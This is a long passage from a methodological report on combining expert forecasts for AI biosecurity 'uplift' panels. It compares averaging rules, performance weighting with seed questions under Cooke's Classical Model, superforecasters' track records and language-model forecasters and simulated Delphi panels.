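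Linear pooling makes sense if one expert is right and the organisers have no idea which. If 400 and 40 successes among 1,000 novices are equally likely, the expected number is 220. Linear pooling therefore suits risk calculations that need an expected number of successes. Odds-based pooling makes more sense if the experts have seen much the same evidence and differ mainly in how strongly they read it. Averaging on the odds scale then partly cancels the errors of those who read it too strongly and those who read it too weakly.

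The choice of averaging rule matters most for very small probabilities. If the virologist said 0.4% instead of 4%, the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 22% to 20%, but the odds-based figure would fall from 14% to 5%. A single answer of 0% would make the odds-based figure zero, whatever the others said. One high estimate, on the other hand, can dominate the arithmetic mean. For a rare catastrophe, where experts may differ by a factor of a thousand, organisers should choose the rule before they see the estimates.

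Averaging ranges can also produce a range that neither expert believes. If the AI specialist is confident of 35% to 45% and the virologist is confident of 3% to 5%, averaging the ends, as the IDEA protocol does, gives 19% to 25%, which looks precise but overlaps neither expert's range. Turning each expert's answers into a full probability distribution and averaging those instead puts half the probability near 4% and half near 40%. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the ends performed poorly against this alternative in large comparisons drawing on 73 expert studies. They still recommend it because it is quick, easy to understand and requires no assumptions about the shape of each distribution. Those are good reasons when experts broadly agree, but weak ones for a panel convened because its members disagree.

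### When an average is too cautious

Both rules can also give an estimate that is too close to the experts' starting point when the experts have different evidence. Suppose the question is whether at least 20% of novices will finish the task in a coming trial, and both experts start at 50%. The AI specialist sees strong results from a new test of the model and moves to 80%. The virologist watches a practice class go well and also moves to 80%. Both rules then give 80%.

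But someone who had seen both the test and the class should be more confident than that. Each piece of evidence multiplied even odds by 4. If the two pieces are independent, together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If both experts had seen only the same test results, 80% would be right, because the second expert would add no new information. So the same two estimates can justify different answers, depending on whether the experts relied on the same evidence.

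Another team in the forecasting tournament, whose work Hanea and colleagues cite, proposed making pooled probabilities more extreme. This is risky on an uplift panel because ten AI specialists who all rely on the same test score don't have ten independent pieces of evidence. The adjustment is also for yes-or-no questions, so it gives no reason to move an estimated share of novices, such as 22%, closer to 0% or 100%.

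Discussion is a more natural remedy. If the virologist describes the class and the AI specialist describes the test, each can take both into account before making a second estimate. Any remaining disagreement is then more likely to be about how to interpret shared evidence, and averaging works well for that kind of disagreement. Pushing the average towards an extreme after that would count the same evidence twice. This all depends on the experts explaining what they know and understanding each other.

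### Who gets invited

Perhaps the most obvious objection to equal weighting is that it gives more influence to whichever field sends more people. The table shows the effect on a twelve-person panel in which every AI specialist estimates 40% and every virologist estimates 4%.

| Panel | Arithmetic mean | Odds-based pool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 AI specialists, 3 virologists | 31% | 25% |
| 6 AI specialists, 6 virologists | 22% | 14% |
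| 3 AI specialists, 9 virologists | 13% | 8% |

The arithmetic mean more than doubles from the bottom row to the top, although nobody's opinion changes. An organiser could cause this unintentionally by inviting people they know. Dropouts can also shift the mean. If three of the virologists left the evenly split panel, it would rise from 22% to 28%.

Using the median doesn't solve the problem. Four of the seven people on RAND's bombing panel were economists. If their answers had been next to one another in the ranking, the median would have been an economist's answer whatever the other three experts thought.

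One remedy is to average within each field first and then average the fields. All three panels in the table would then give 22%, or 14% with odds-based pooling. The drawback is that each member of the smaller field has more influence. With nine AI specialists and three virologists, each virologist has a sixth of the weight and each AI specialist has an eighteenth. If one virologist switched from 4% to 34%, the result would rise by 5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 in a plain average of all twelve. This method works poorly when a field has only one or two members.

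Organisers also have to decide what counts as a field. The survey by Parry and colleagues included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. A plain average would give the virologists 22% of the weight. They would have 33% if each of the three groups counted equally, but only 18% if the organisers combined them with the biosecurity experts and gave that combined group half. None of these choices is neutral, so organisers need to settle the groups before collecting estimates. They also need a reason to weight the fields equally, because virologists may know much more than AI specialists about one question and much less about another.

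The other remedy is to report results by group. The IDEA protocol already calls for publishing individual estimates, and organisers could add each person's field to their codename. If readers see that nine AI specialists averaged 40% and three virologists averaged 4%, they can work out both the 31% and the 22%, and see that the difference comes entirely from who was on the panel.

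## Weight each expert by performance on test questions

Equal weighting makes sense when organisers can't tell which of their experts estimate well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed his method at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s, argues that organisers can find out by testing the experts. In Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, experts answer seed questions as well as the panel's real questions. The organisers know the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, and they give more weight on the real questions to experts who do well on the seed questions.

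Most experts do badly on such tests. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that about three-quarters of 530 experts would fail a standard statistical test of calibration at the 5% level. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, note that the people with the most detailed knowledge are sometimes poor at judging their own uncertainty. A virologist, for example, may know why beginners' cell cultures die but still be far too sure about how many beginners will fail.

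Cooke and Goossens also see testing as a way for people who disagree to reach a result they can all accept. The group agrees on the scoring method before anyone knows what it will produce, and anyone who later rejects the result has to say what was wrong with the method. AI specialists and virologists could accept this procedure even if they disagree about AI.

### How the scoring works

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer lies below the lowest number, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one, and a 5% chance that it lies above the highest. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bands with probabilities p₁ to p₄ of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

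Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall into the bands about as often as they should. If there are N seed questions, and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true answers that fell into each band, the organisers calculate

D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty band adds nothing. D is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large through bad luck:

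statistical accuracy = P(χ² ≥ D)

Here χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, the standard distribution for comparing observed counts with expected ones. A score near zero means chance is a poor explanation for the expert's misses.

Experts could do well on this measure by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also scores informativeness. The organisers set a full range for each question, such as 0 to 100 for a percentage, and work out the shares of it, r₁ to r₄, that the expert's four bands cover:

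informativeness = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the full range scores zero. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles. When a quantity has no natural limits, the full range runs from the lowest to the highest of the experts' values and the true answer, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end.

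The organisers average each expert's informativeness over the seed questions and combine the two scores:

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy is at least α

weight = 0, if statistical accuracy is below α

They then divide each weight by the total, so the weights add up to 1, and use them to average the experts' full probability distributions. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) describes three ways to choose the cutoff α. Organisers can pick the value that makes the pooled answers score best on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. They can use a fixed threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01, or they can set α so low that everyone keeps some weight. With a cutoff in place, experts maximise their long-run expected weight only by giving their true beliefs. This no longer holds if organisers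 decide to include everyone after seeing the scores.

### Ten seed questions and two experts

Suppose the AI specialist and the virologist from the running example each answer ten seed questions.

| Position of the true answer | Expected | AI specialist | Virologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
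| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| D | | 0.89 | 21.1 |
| Statistical accuracy | | 0.83 | 0.0001 |

The AI specialist has the best score possible with ten questions, since a perfect score would require half an answer to fall into a band. Seven of the ten true answers fell outside the virologist's 90% ranges, when only about one should have.

The virologist's narrow ranges don't make up for poor calibration. If the virologist's informativeness is 2 and the AI specialist's is 1, their combined scores are 0.0002 and 0.83, and the AI specialist gets more than 99.9% of the weight. A cutoff of 0.05 would remove the virologist. The pooled estimate for the laboratory task would be about 40%, compared with 22% under equal weighting. If the two experts had swapped results on the seed questions, the pooled estimate would be about 4%.

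Ten questions are enough to expose a gap this large, but smaller differences can be artefacts of the scoring method. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes two imaginary experts who give identical 5% and 95% quantiles and differ only in four of their medians. The first expert's four medians are exactly right. Because an exact hit counts towards the lower band, the true values fall 1, 6, 2 and 1 across that expert's four bands, which gives a score of 0.39, while the second expert scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane consider both well calibrated and advise against reading much into the difference, but the weighting formula still gives the second expert roughly twice as much weight.

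### Giving less weight to unsure answers

The standard weights are the same for every question, which is awkward for a joint panel. A virologist may know a lot about cell culture and very little about how fast AI models improve. Item-specific weights deal with this by using the expert's informativeness on the particular question instead of the average:

weight on a question = statistical accuracy × informativeness on that question

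Item-specific weights use the same cutoff. An expert who gives a wide range on a question gets less weight on that question, so the organisers don't have to decide who is qualified to answer it. This works only if experts recognise when a question is outside their expertise. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that item-specific weights perform better as experts get more training in probability.

The results can also depend on a technical setting. In the running example, the AI specialist's best guess was 40% with a range of 10% to 70%, and the virologist's was 4% with a range of 1% to 12%. We treat the ends of those ranges as 5% and 95% quantiles and assume both experts had the same statistical accuracy on the seed questions.

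| Scale for informativeness | AI specialist's score | Virologist's score | Virologist's weight | Weighted average of best guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0% to 100% | 0.24 | 1.93 | 89% | 8% |
| Logarithmic, 0.5% to 100% | 0.76 | 0.44 | 37% | 27% |

The virologist's range looks much narrower on an ordinary scale because it spans only 11 percentage points, but the AI specialist's range is narrower on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1% to 10% is as long as the step from 10% to 100%. Hanea and Nane suggest the logarithmic scale when answers span more than four orders of magnitude, so the ordinary scale would apply here, but they acknowledge that no theory supports the choice. When two professions give answers at opposite ends of the scale, organisers should choose the type of scale in advance and report how much that choice affects the result.

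### Evidence that the weights help

The main validation covers 49 studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, on subjects including food-borne disease and melting ice sheets. The answers to a panel's real questions rarely become known in time to check the panel's estimates. Cooke and colleagues therefore used about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and tested the result on the rest. They averaged over every possible split, so a study with ten seed questions had 45 splits, one for each way to choose eight. Performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in five million.

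The improvement came from informativeness. Average statistical accuracy was slightly lower with performance weights (0.43 compared with 0.54), but neither figure is concerning because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only 0.5. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), an earlier analysis of 33 of these studies, found that performance weighting was about twice as informative as equal weighting when at least half the seed questions were used to set the weights.

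Performance weighting therefore gives a panel much narrower ranges that are slightly less reliable. The 42 wins are on a score that multiplies reliability by narrowness, and the method sets its weights the same way. An organisation deciding whether to release a model might care more about not underestimating uplift, and could reasonably prefer the wider ranges.

A panel can get much of the benefit without any weighting. In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, and the true number was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but pooling their full distributions and taking the middle of the result came close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 such predictions, averaging the middle estimates typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as pooling distributions with equal weights, and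 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Most of the gain came from asking for ranges and pooling them. The comparison also favored the performance weights, because the same seed questions were used to set and test them.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, a thousand times. If the differences were just luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would be higher than the typical scrambled panel's in about half the studies. It was higher in 42 of 49. In 20 studies, it was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels, while luck alone would produce two or three such cases. They estimate that perhaps a fifth of the panels had no real differences between experts that weighting could use.

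Even when the differences are real, the weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one version, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were used. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests validate the method but not the particular weights a panel ends up with. Replacing a few seed questions could therefore switch a joint panel's result from one profession's view to the other's.

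### Critics and a test in ecology

Cooke co-wrote most of this research, and other researchers have questioned it in a dispute that Colson and Cooke recount. Robert Clemen proposed removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights and testing them on the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng applied this test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked at 40 studies.

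Cooke replies that this test is biased against performance weighting, and illustrates the bias with a coin. One expert gives an 80% chance of heads and another gives 20%. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so an equal average gives heads a 50% chance. Removing one tail leaves tosses that favour the first expert by 4 to 1, which raises the weighted forecast for heads to 68%. The missing toss was a tail, which this forecast gives a 32% chance. Whether the missing toss is a head or a tail, the expert who was more wrong about it gains weight just before the test. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about a hundred times worse than it should.

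The example shows why removing single questions can mislead, but also how far one question can move the weights when there are only ten. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ substantially from the published scores for the same studies, and that Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against the standard software. Clemen suggested another test, which measures how close the middle estimate came to the truth. On that test, performance weighting did better in 74% of about 75 million comparisons, all on questions not used to set the weights.

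The benefit of performance weighting varies a lot between studies. In a study listed as "Biol_Agent", it scored about twice as high as equal weighting on the held-out questions. In one listed as "San Diego", it scored less than half as high, although it had beaten equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights. The results depended most on how well calibrated the best expert was. If nobody on an uplift panel can estimate well, performance weighting will help little.

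In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (2020), Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's method to the Great Barrier Reef predictions they had already used to test the IDEA protocol, and found a modest benefit. The typical group had a combined score of 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with performance weights when the researchers chose the cutoff that scored best. The gain was again in informativeness, as typical statistical accuracy stayed at 0.36. They tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, which favors performance weighting, and they warn that improvement is not guaranteed in other cases.

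They also point out that the scores don't reward close guesses. An expert whose middle estimate was exactly right on nine of ten questions could still fail the 5% test, with answers falling 1, 9, 0, 0. A panel that mostly needs a good single estimate should check that performance weighting improves that estimate before relying on the weighting.

### Seed questions for two professions

All these studies drew their seed questions from the experts' own field. AI specialists and virologists don't share a field, so the choice of questions can determine which group gets more weight.

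| Seed questions | Position of the true answers | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Five on virology | 0, 3, 2, 0 | 0.74 |
| Five on AI | 2, 1, 0, 2 | 0.002 |
| All ten | 2, 4, 2, 2 | 0.075 |

The virologist would score well on a virology test and close to zero on an AI test, and an AI specialist could do the reverse. On the mixed test, the virologist would just pass a cutoff of 0.05 but would get only a tenth of the weight of an equally informative colleague who scored 0.83.

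In principle, experts can maintain their statistical accuracy on unfamiliar questions by giving wide ranges. A virologist with no idea how a new model will score on a programming test could give 5%, 50% and 95% as low, middle and high estimates, which would reduce informativeness but not statistical accuracy. Mixed seed questions would then test whether experts know the limits of their knowledge, which is useful on a panel where everyone must judge questions outside their own field.

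There is little evidence on whether this skill carries over between subjects, though it seems to when the subjects are nearly the same. In a Dutch study of property investment, the seed questions were about office rents in large cities and the real questions were about rents for one firm's buildings. The actual rents became known a year later. Cooke and Goossens report that with these rents included in the scoring, performance weighting had a statistical accuracy of 0.82 and equal weighting had 0.005.

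General-knowledge questions are too far from the experts' subject to be good test questions. Cooke and Goossens cite research showing that scores on almanac questions don't predict how well experts do in their own field. The kind of task can matter too. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Testing experts on simple quantities may therefore be a poor way to weight their conditional forecasts.

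Virology and AI fall somewhere between the examples of office rents and almanacs. Hanea and Nane say researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields, and Hemming and colleagues call for research on how far seed questions can be from the topic before they stop being useful. Until then, a high score on virology questions is weak evidence that a virologist can judge AI uplift, and the same goes for an AI specialist who is good at predicting test scores.

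### Three designs for an uplift panel

For panels that cover more than one discipline, Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seed questions or, if resources allow, separate panels with their own questions. The balanced set is easier to organise. AI questions are plentiful because organisers can ask what a forthcoming model will score on a published test and have the answer within weeks. For virology, they could use unpublished records from teaching laboratories, such as how many students completed a procedure at the first attempt. But organisers would need to justify dividing the questions equally between the two fields, just as they would need to justify giving the two professions equal weight.

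Balance doesn't help if the experts have no relevant knowledge to apply to the questions. In a study of space debris, the seed questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers went up and down almost at random. Cooke and Goossens judged the choice of questions a failure for this reason. Asking virologists about month-to-month changes in AI test scores could fail in the same way.

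The second design gives each expert a separate weight for each part of the problem. Scores on AI questions would determine the weight of an expert's judgments about what a model can do, and scores on laboratory questions would determine the weight of their judgments about what novices can do. This avoids penalising virologists for not knowing about AI. As a precedent, analysts in a study of gas pipelines split both the experts and the seed questions into a corrosion panel and an environmental panel, but only after collecting the answers. An uplift panel should decide on the split beforehand.

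Using two separate tests also requires more questions. Studies often use about ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more, so two tests could require 30. Cooke and Goossens say that experts tire after two hours. Neither test covers how much a model's advice helps a person at the lab bench, a question that spans both fields.

The third design tests everyone on uplift itself. Organisers would find trials that had finished but not yet published their results, and ask both professions to predict how people with and without AI had done. Neither profession would have an obvious advantage. Hanea and Nane think the best seed questions are predictions from the same subject as the real questions, and questions about these trials would come closest to that.

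It is hard to find enough test questions. One trial may report many results, but they involve the same people and the same model, so they don't amount to many independent tests. In a Dutch study of flood defences, Cooke and Goossens scored experts against 47 measurements but counted them as only ten, partly because several belonged to the same estimate. Low success rates are also a problem, because if no novice finishes a task, the true answer is 0, and an expert who correctly expected almost nobody to succeed can still be marked wrong. Hemming and colleagues had two such questions in the reef study and recommend avoiding counts that are often zero. Organisers could instead ask about tasks that a fair number of novices complete, or about how long people took.

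Questions about the chance of a single event, such as an attack within a year, are harder still, and uplift panels often ask them. Hanea and Nane explain that the standard method is for continuous quantities, that the version for yes-or-no events needs many more seed questions, and that organisers shouldn't mix the two types. There are also no suitable seed questions for the rarest harms. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* notes that many elicitation projects, by contrast, have the advantage of concrete questions that are answered soon. Cooke and Goossens accept that their method can't produce an agreed scientific answer when nobody can find relevant seed questions.

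Of the three designs, testing experts on unpublished uplift results best matches the question the panel has to answer, even if organisers must add laboratory and AI questions to fill out the set. They should publish each expert's scores by subject, so that readers can see whether someone received less weight because they judged uplift poorly or because they were overconfident about another field. They should also set the cutoff low enough that several experts keep some weight. In 15 of the 45 early studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. Cooke and Goossens argue that the other experts' knowledge usually adds nothing new, but that is hard to believe when the excluded experts come from a different profession. They have no scientific objection to equal weights if the result is well enough calibrated, so an uplift panel could run the test and still decide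 to weight everyone equally.

No published panel on AI uplift appears to have used Cooke's method. The closest example with human experts is an information-security panel in the Delft database, which had 13 experts and ten seed questions and long predates today's AI systems. In that panel, performance weighting was slightly less statistically accurate than equal weighting (0.71 compared with 0.80) but about 70% more informative. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play the experts in a Delphi panel on AI-assisted cyberattacks, and checked their calibration on related quantities with known answers. A full study with human experts usually takes one to three person-months, according to Cooke and Goossens, much of it spent writing clear questions that any careful panel would need anyway.

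## Rely on forecasters or language models from outside both fields

Cooke's method needs seed questions about uplift, and organisers have few to choose from. They could instead turn to people outside both fields who have already forecast accurately on other subjects. Superforecasters are the usual candidates. Language models are now another option, because they predict world events about as well as professional forecasters and cost much less.

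### The case for generalists

Superforecasters got their name in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The developers of the IDEA protocol also competed in it. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers, selected the most accurate 2% and put them in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), these teams won easily, even against the intelligence agency's own analysts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a pooled Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better.

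Superforecasters still do well on questions of this kind. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) that they scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). The Alaska race was still undecided, but the superforecasters would have stayed ahead whoever won. However, races held on the same night tend to swing together, so the 16 races amount to fewer than 16 independent tests.

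A superforecaster usually starts from a base rate, which is how often something similar has happened before, and then adjusts it for the current case. In the running example, a superforecaster might start from the laboratory trial in which 4 of 77 novices with AI, or about 5%, finished the core tasks, then raise that to 8% because models have improved since. The AI specialist started from test scores and the virologist from memories of students, neither of which is a count of how often novices succeed.

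Generalists also have no field to defend, unlike the communities at the 2014 workshop on synthetic biology, and superforecasters have no laboratory to fund or AI model to sell. Knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee good forecasts about it. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

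### What an outsider can miss

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) agrees that experts are often poor forecasters in their own area, but adds that superforecasting skill doesn't necessarily transfer from one subject to another. Superforecasters weren't selected for predicting what beginners can do in a laboratory. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. Organisers can write a precise question about a planned trial, but "would this model significantly help a novice?" has no agreed answer to score forecasts against.

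Base rates also fail when a trend breaks. Suppose a new model can watch a beginner through a camera and point out a mistake before the cells die. A trial in which novices typed questions to an older model would be a poor guide to how much the new one helps. A forecaster would have to know both what the new model can do and which mistakes ruin beginners' experiments to see this in advance. A superforecaster can read about both, but may not recognise which detail matters.

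### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, compared generalists with specialists in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The "domain experts" included AI specialists, so the term is broader than "domain scientist". The teams separated experts from superforecasters rather than AI specialists from biologists.

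*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts. Substantial disagreement remained, but the paper still treats the results as the best available estimates of the risk of future biological catastrophes.

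By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
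| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four rows of the table, but these results weren't independent, because they all followed from language models improving faster than most people expected. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each row and multiplying the four answers gives about 65, so independent results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If we count the results as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. The experts also underestimated AI progress, giving only a 9% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level as early as it did.

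Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million.

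In both subjects, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. This caution made their forecasts more accurate where progress stalled but less accurate where it sped up. Uplift estimates may involve both situations, because AI test scores have risen quickly while beginners' lab skills may change slowly. If so, a superforecaster's caution is a bigger problem when predicting what information the next model can provide than when predicting what a novice can do with it.

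Across all the questions with answers, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily have been chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. *Asking Better Questions* lists Tetlock as the institute's president, so the institute had no obvious reason to want superforecasters to fail to beat the experts.

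Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and the median didn't beat trend extrapolation.

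The correlations between accuracy on these short-term questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so an organiser can't use the superforecasters' record to argue that their estimates of AI-assisted catastrophe deserve more weight. More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on which the groups differ sharply. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

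### Forecasts since then

The superforecasters' caution about AI continued after 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate reached $100 billion in July.

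Specialists have sometimes been badly wrong too. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

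Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts, though more bullish than most, were still too low. In early 2025, it was unclear whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how a steady trend looks on a percentage scale. If a test score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months will predict 10% after another 18 months, while someone who doubles the score every six months will predict 32%. Both are extending the current trend, so even a panel that adopts a simple trend rule needs someone who knows how AI scores usually behave.

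Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI checked a survey about progress during 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, compared with an actual score of 40.7%. But the median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that researchers use to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to cause no large change in GDP or employment by now. Uplift depends on both what models can do and what people do with them, so these mixed results don't show whether a superforecaster's uplift estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

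Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a survey that repeated a question asked nine months earlier, about AI's impact on society by 2040. On a scale where credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. On two other questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do.

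| Milestone | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2028 | 2030 |
| Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists, if that happens this century | 2047 | 2050 |

Superforecasters are supposed to be good at changing their minds when the facts change, and these figures suggest that they do. But an uplift panel may have to advise on a model before its release, and a correction nine months later would be too late. It would help if the superforecasters got a briefing on the model from AI specialists before giving any numbers.

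Few panels have used superforecasters in this way. METR, a group that tests AI systems, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). Participants predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how that would affect society, if AI systems reached certain levels of ability. Like many uplift estimates, these forecasts were conditional, but the pilot included no domain scientists. Parry and colleagues came closer to the subject by asking superforecasters to predict the results of a laboratory trial.

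### Language models as forecasters

AI forecasting systems have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between its professional forecasters and bots, AI programs that make predictions without human help. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bot team by about 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals led the ten best bots by only 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

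The individual results are slightly better for the humans, since four professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots made the bot team worse. A team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals, so an organiser can't make up for weak models by running many of them.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, now considers them close, and mentions that the Forecasting Research Institute found them statistically level with skilled humans on its own test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for superforecasters working with AI.

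Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional forecasts among the open problems because nobody yet knows how well the models' success carries over to them. Estimating how many novices would finish a task if they had a particular model requires a conditional forecast, so a bot's high rank in these contests is only indirect evidence that it can make that estimate.

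### A panel of simulated experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had a language model play every role in a Delphi study. For cybersecurity, they wrote five personas, short descriptions of imaginary experts for the model to answer as. These were a network defense specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

Each persona receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with reasons. Another copy of the model acts as mediator and summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying which persona made them. The personas then revise their answers, and the researchers take the mean or median. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz reran a human study of ransomware with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes, for about $11.

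To test accuracy, they used three published sets of hacking tasks on which other researchers had already scored AI agents. They hid one score at a time and asked the five personas to estimate it from the remaining scores and short descriptions of the agents. This test had only one round and no mediator. The table shows the average errors in percentage points.

| Set of tasks | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other scores |
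|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for these two models, though newer models have since replaced both. Lorenz and Fritz measured calibration by sorting the estimates into ten-point bands and comparing the average estimate in each band with the average true score. The typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. The personas' uncertainty ranges were much less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks.

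This is good evidence that a simulated panel can estimate an AI agent's test score, which is the part of the uplift question that AI specialists already know most about. It is much weaker evidence that a panel can estimate what a person would achieve with the agent's help. The largest error on CyberGym came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent the panel could see. A panel assessing a new leading model would face the same problem, so simulated experts may miss a trend break, as superforecasters did.

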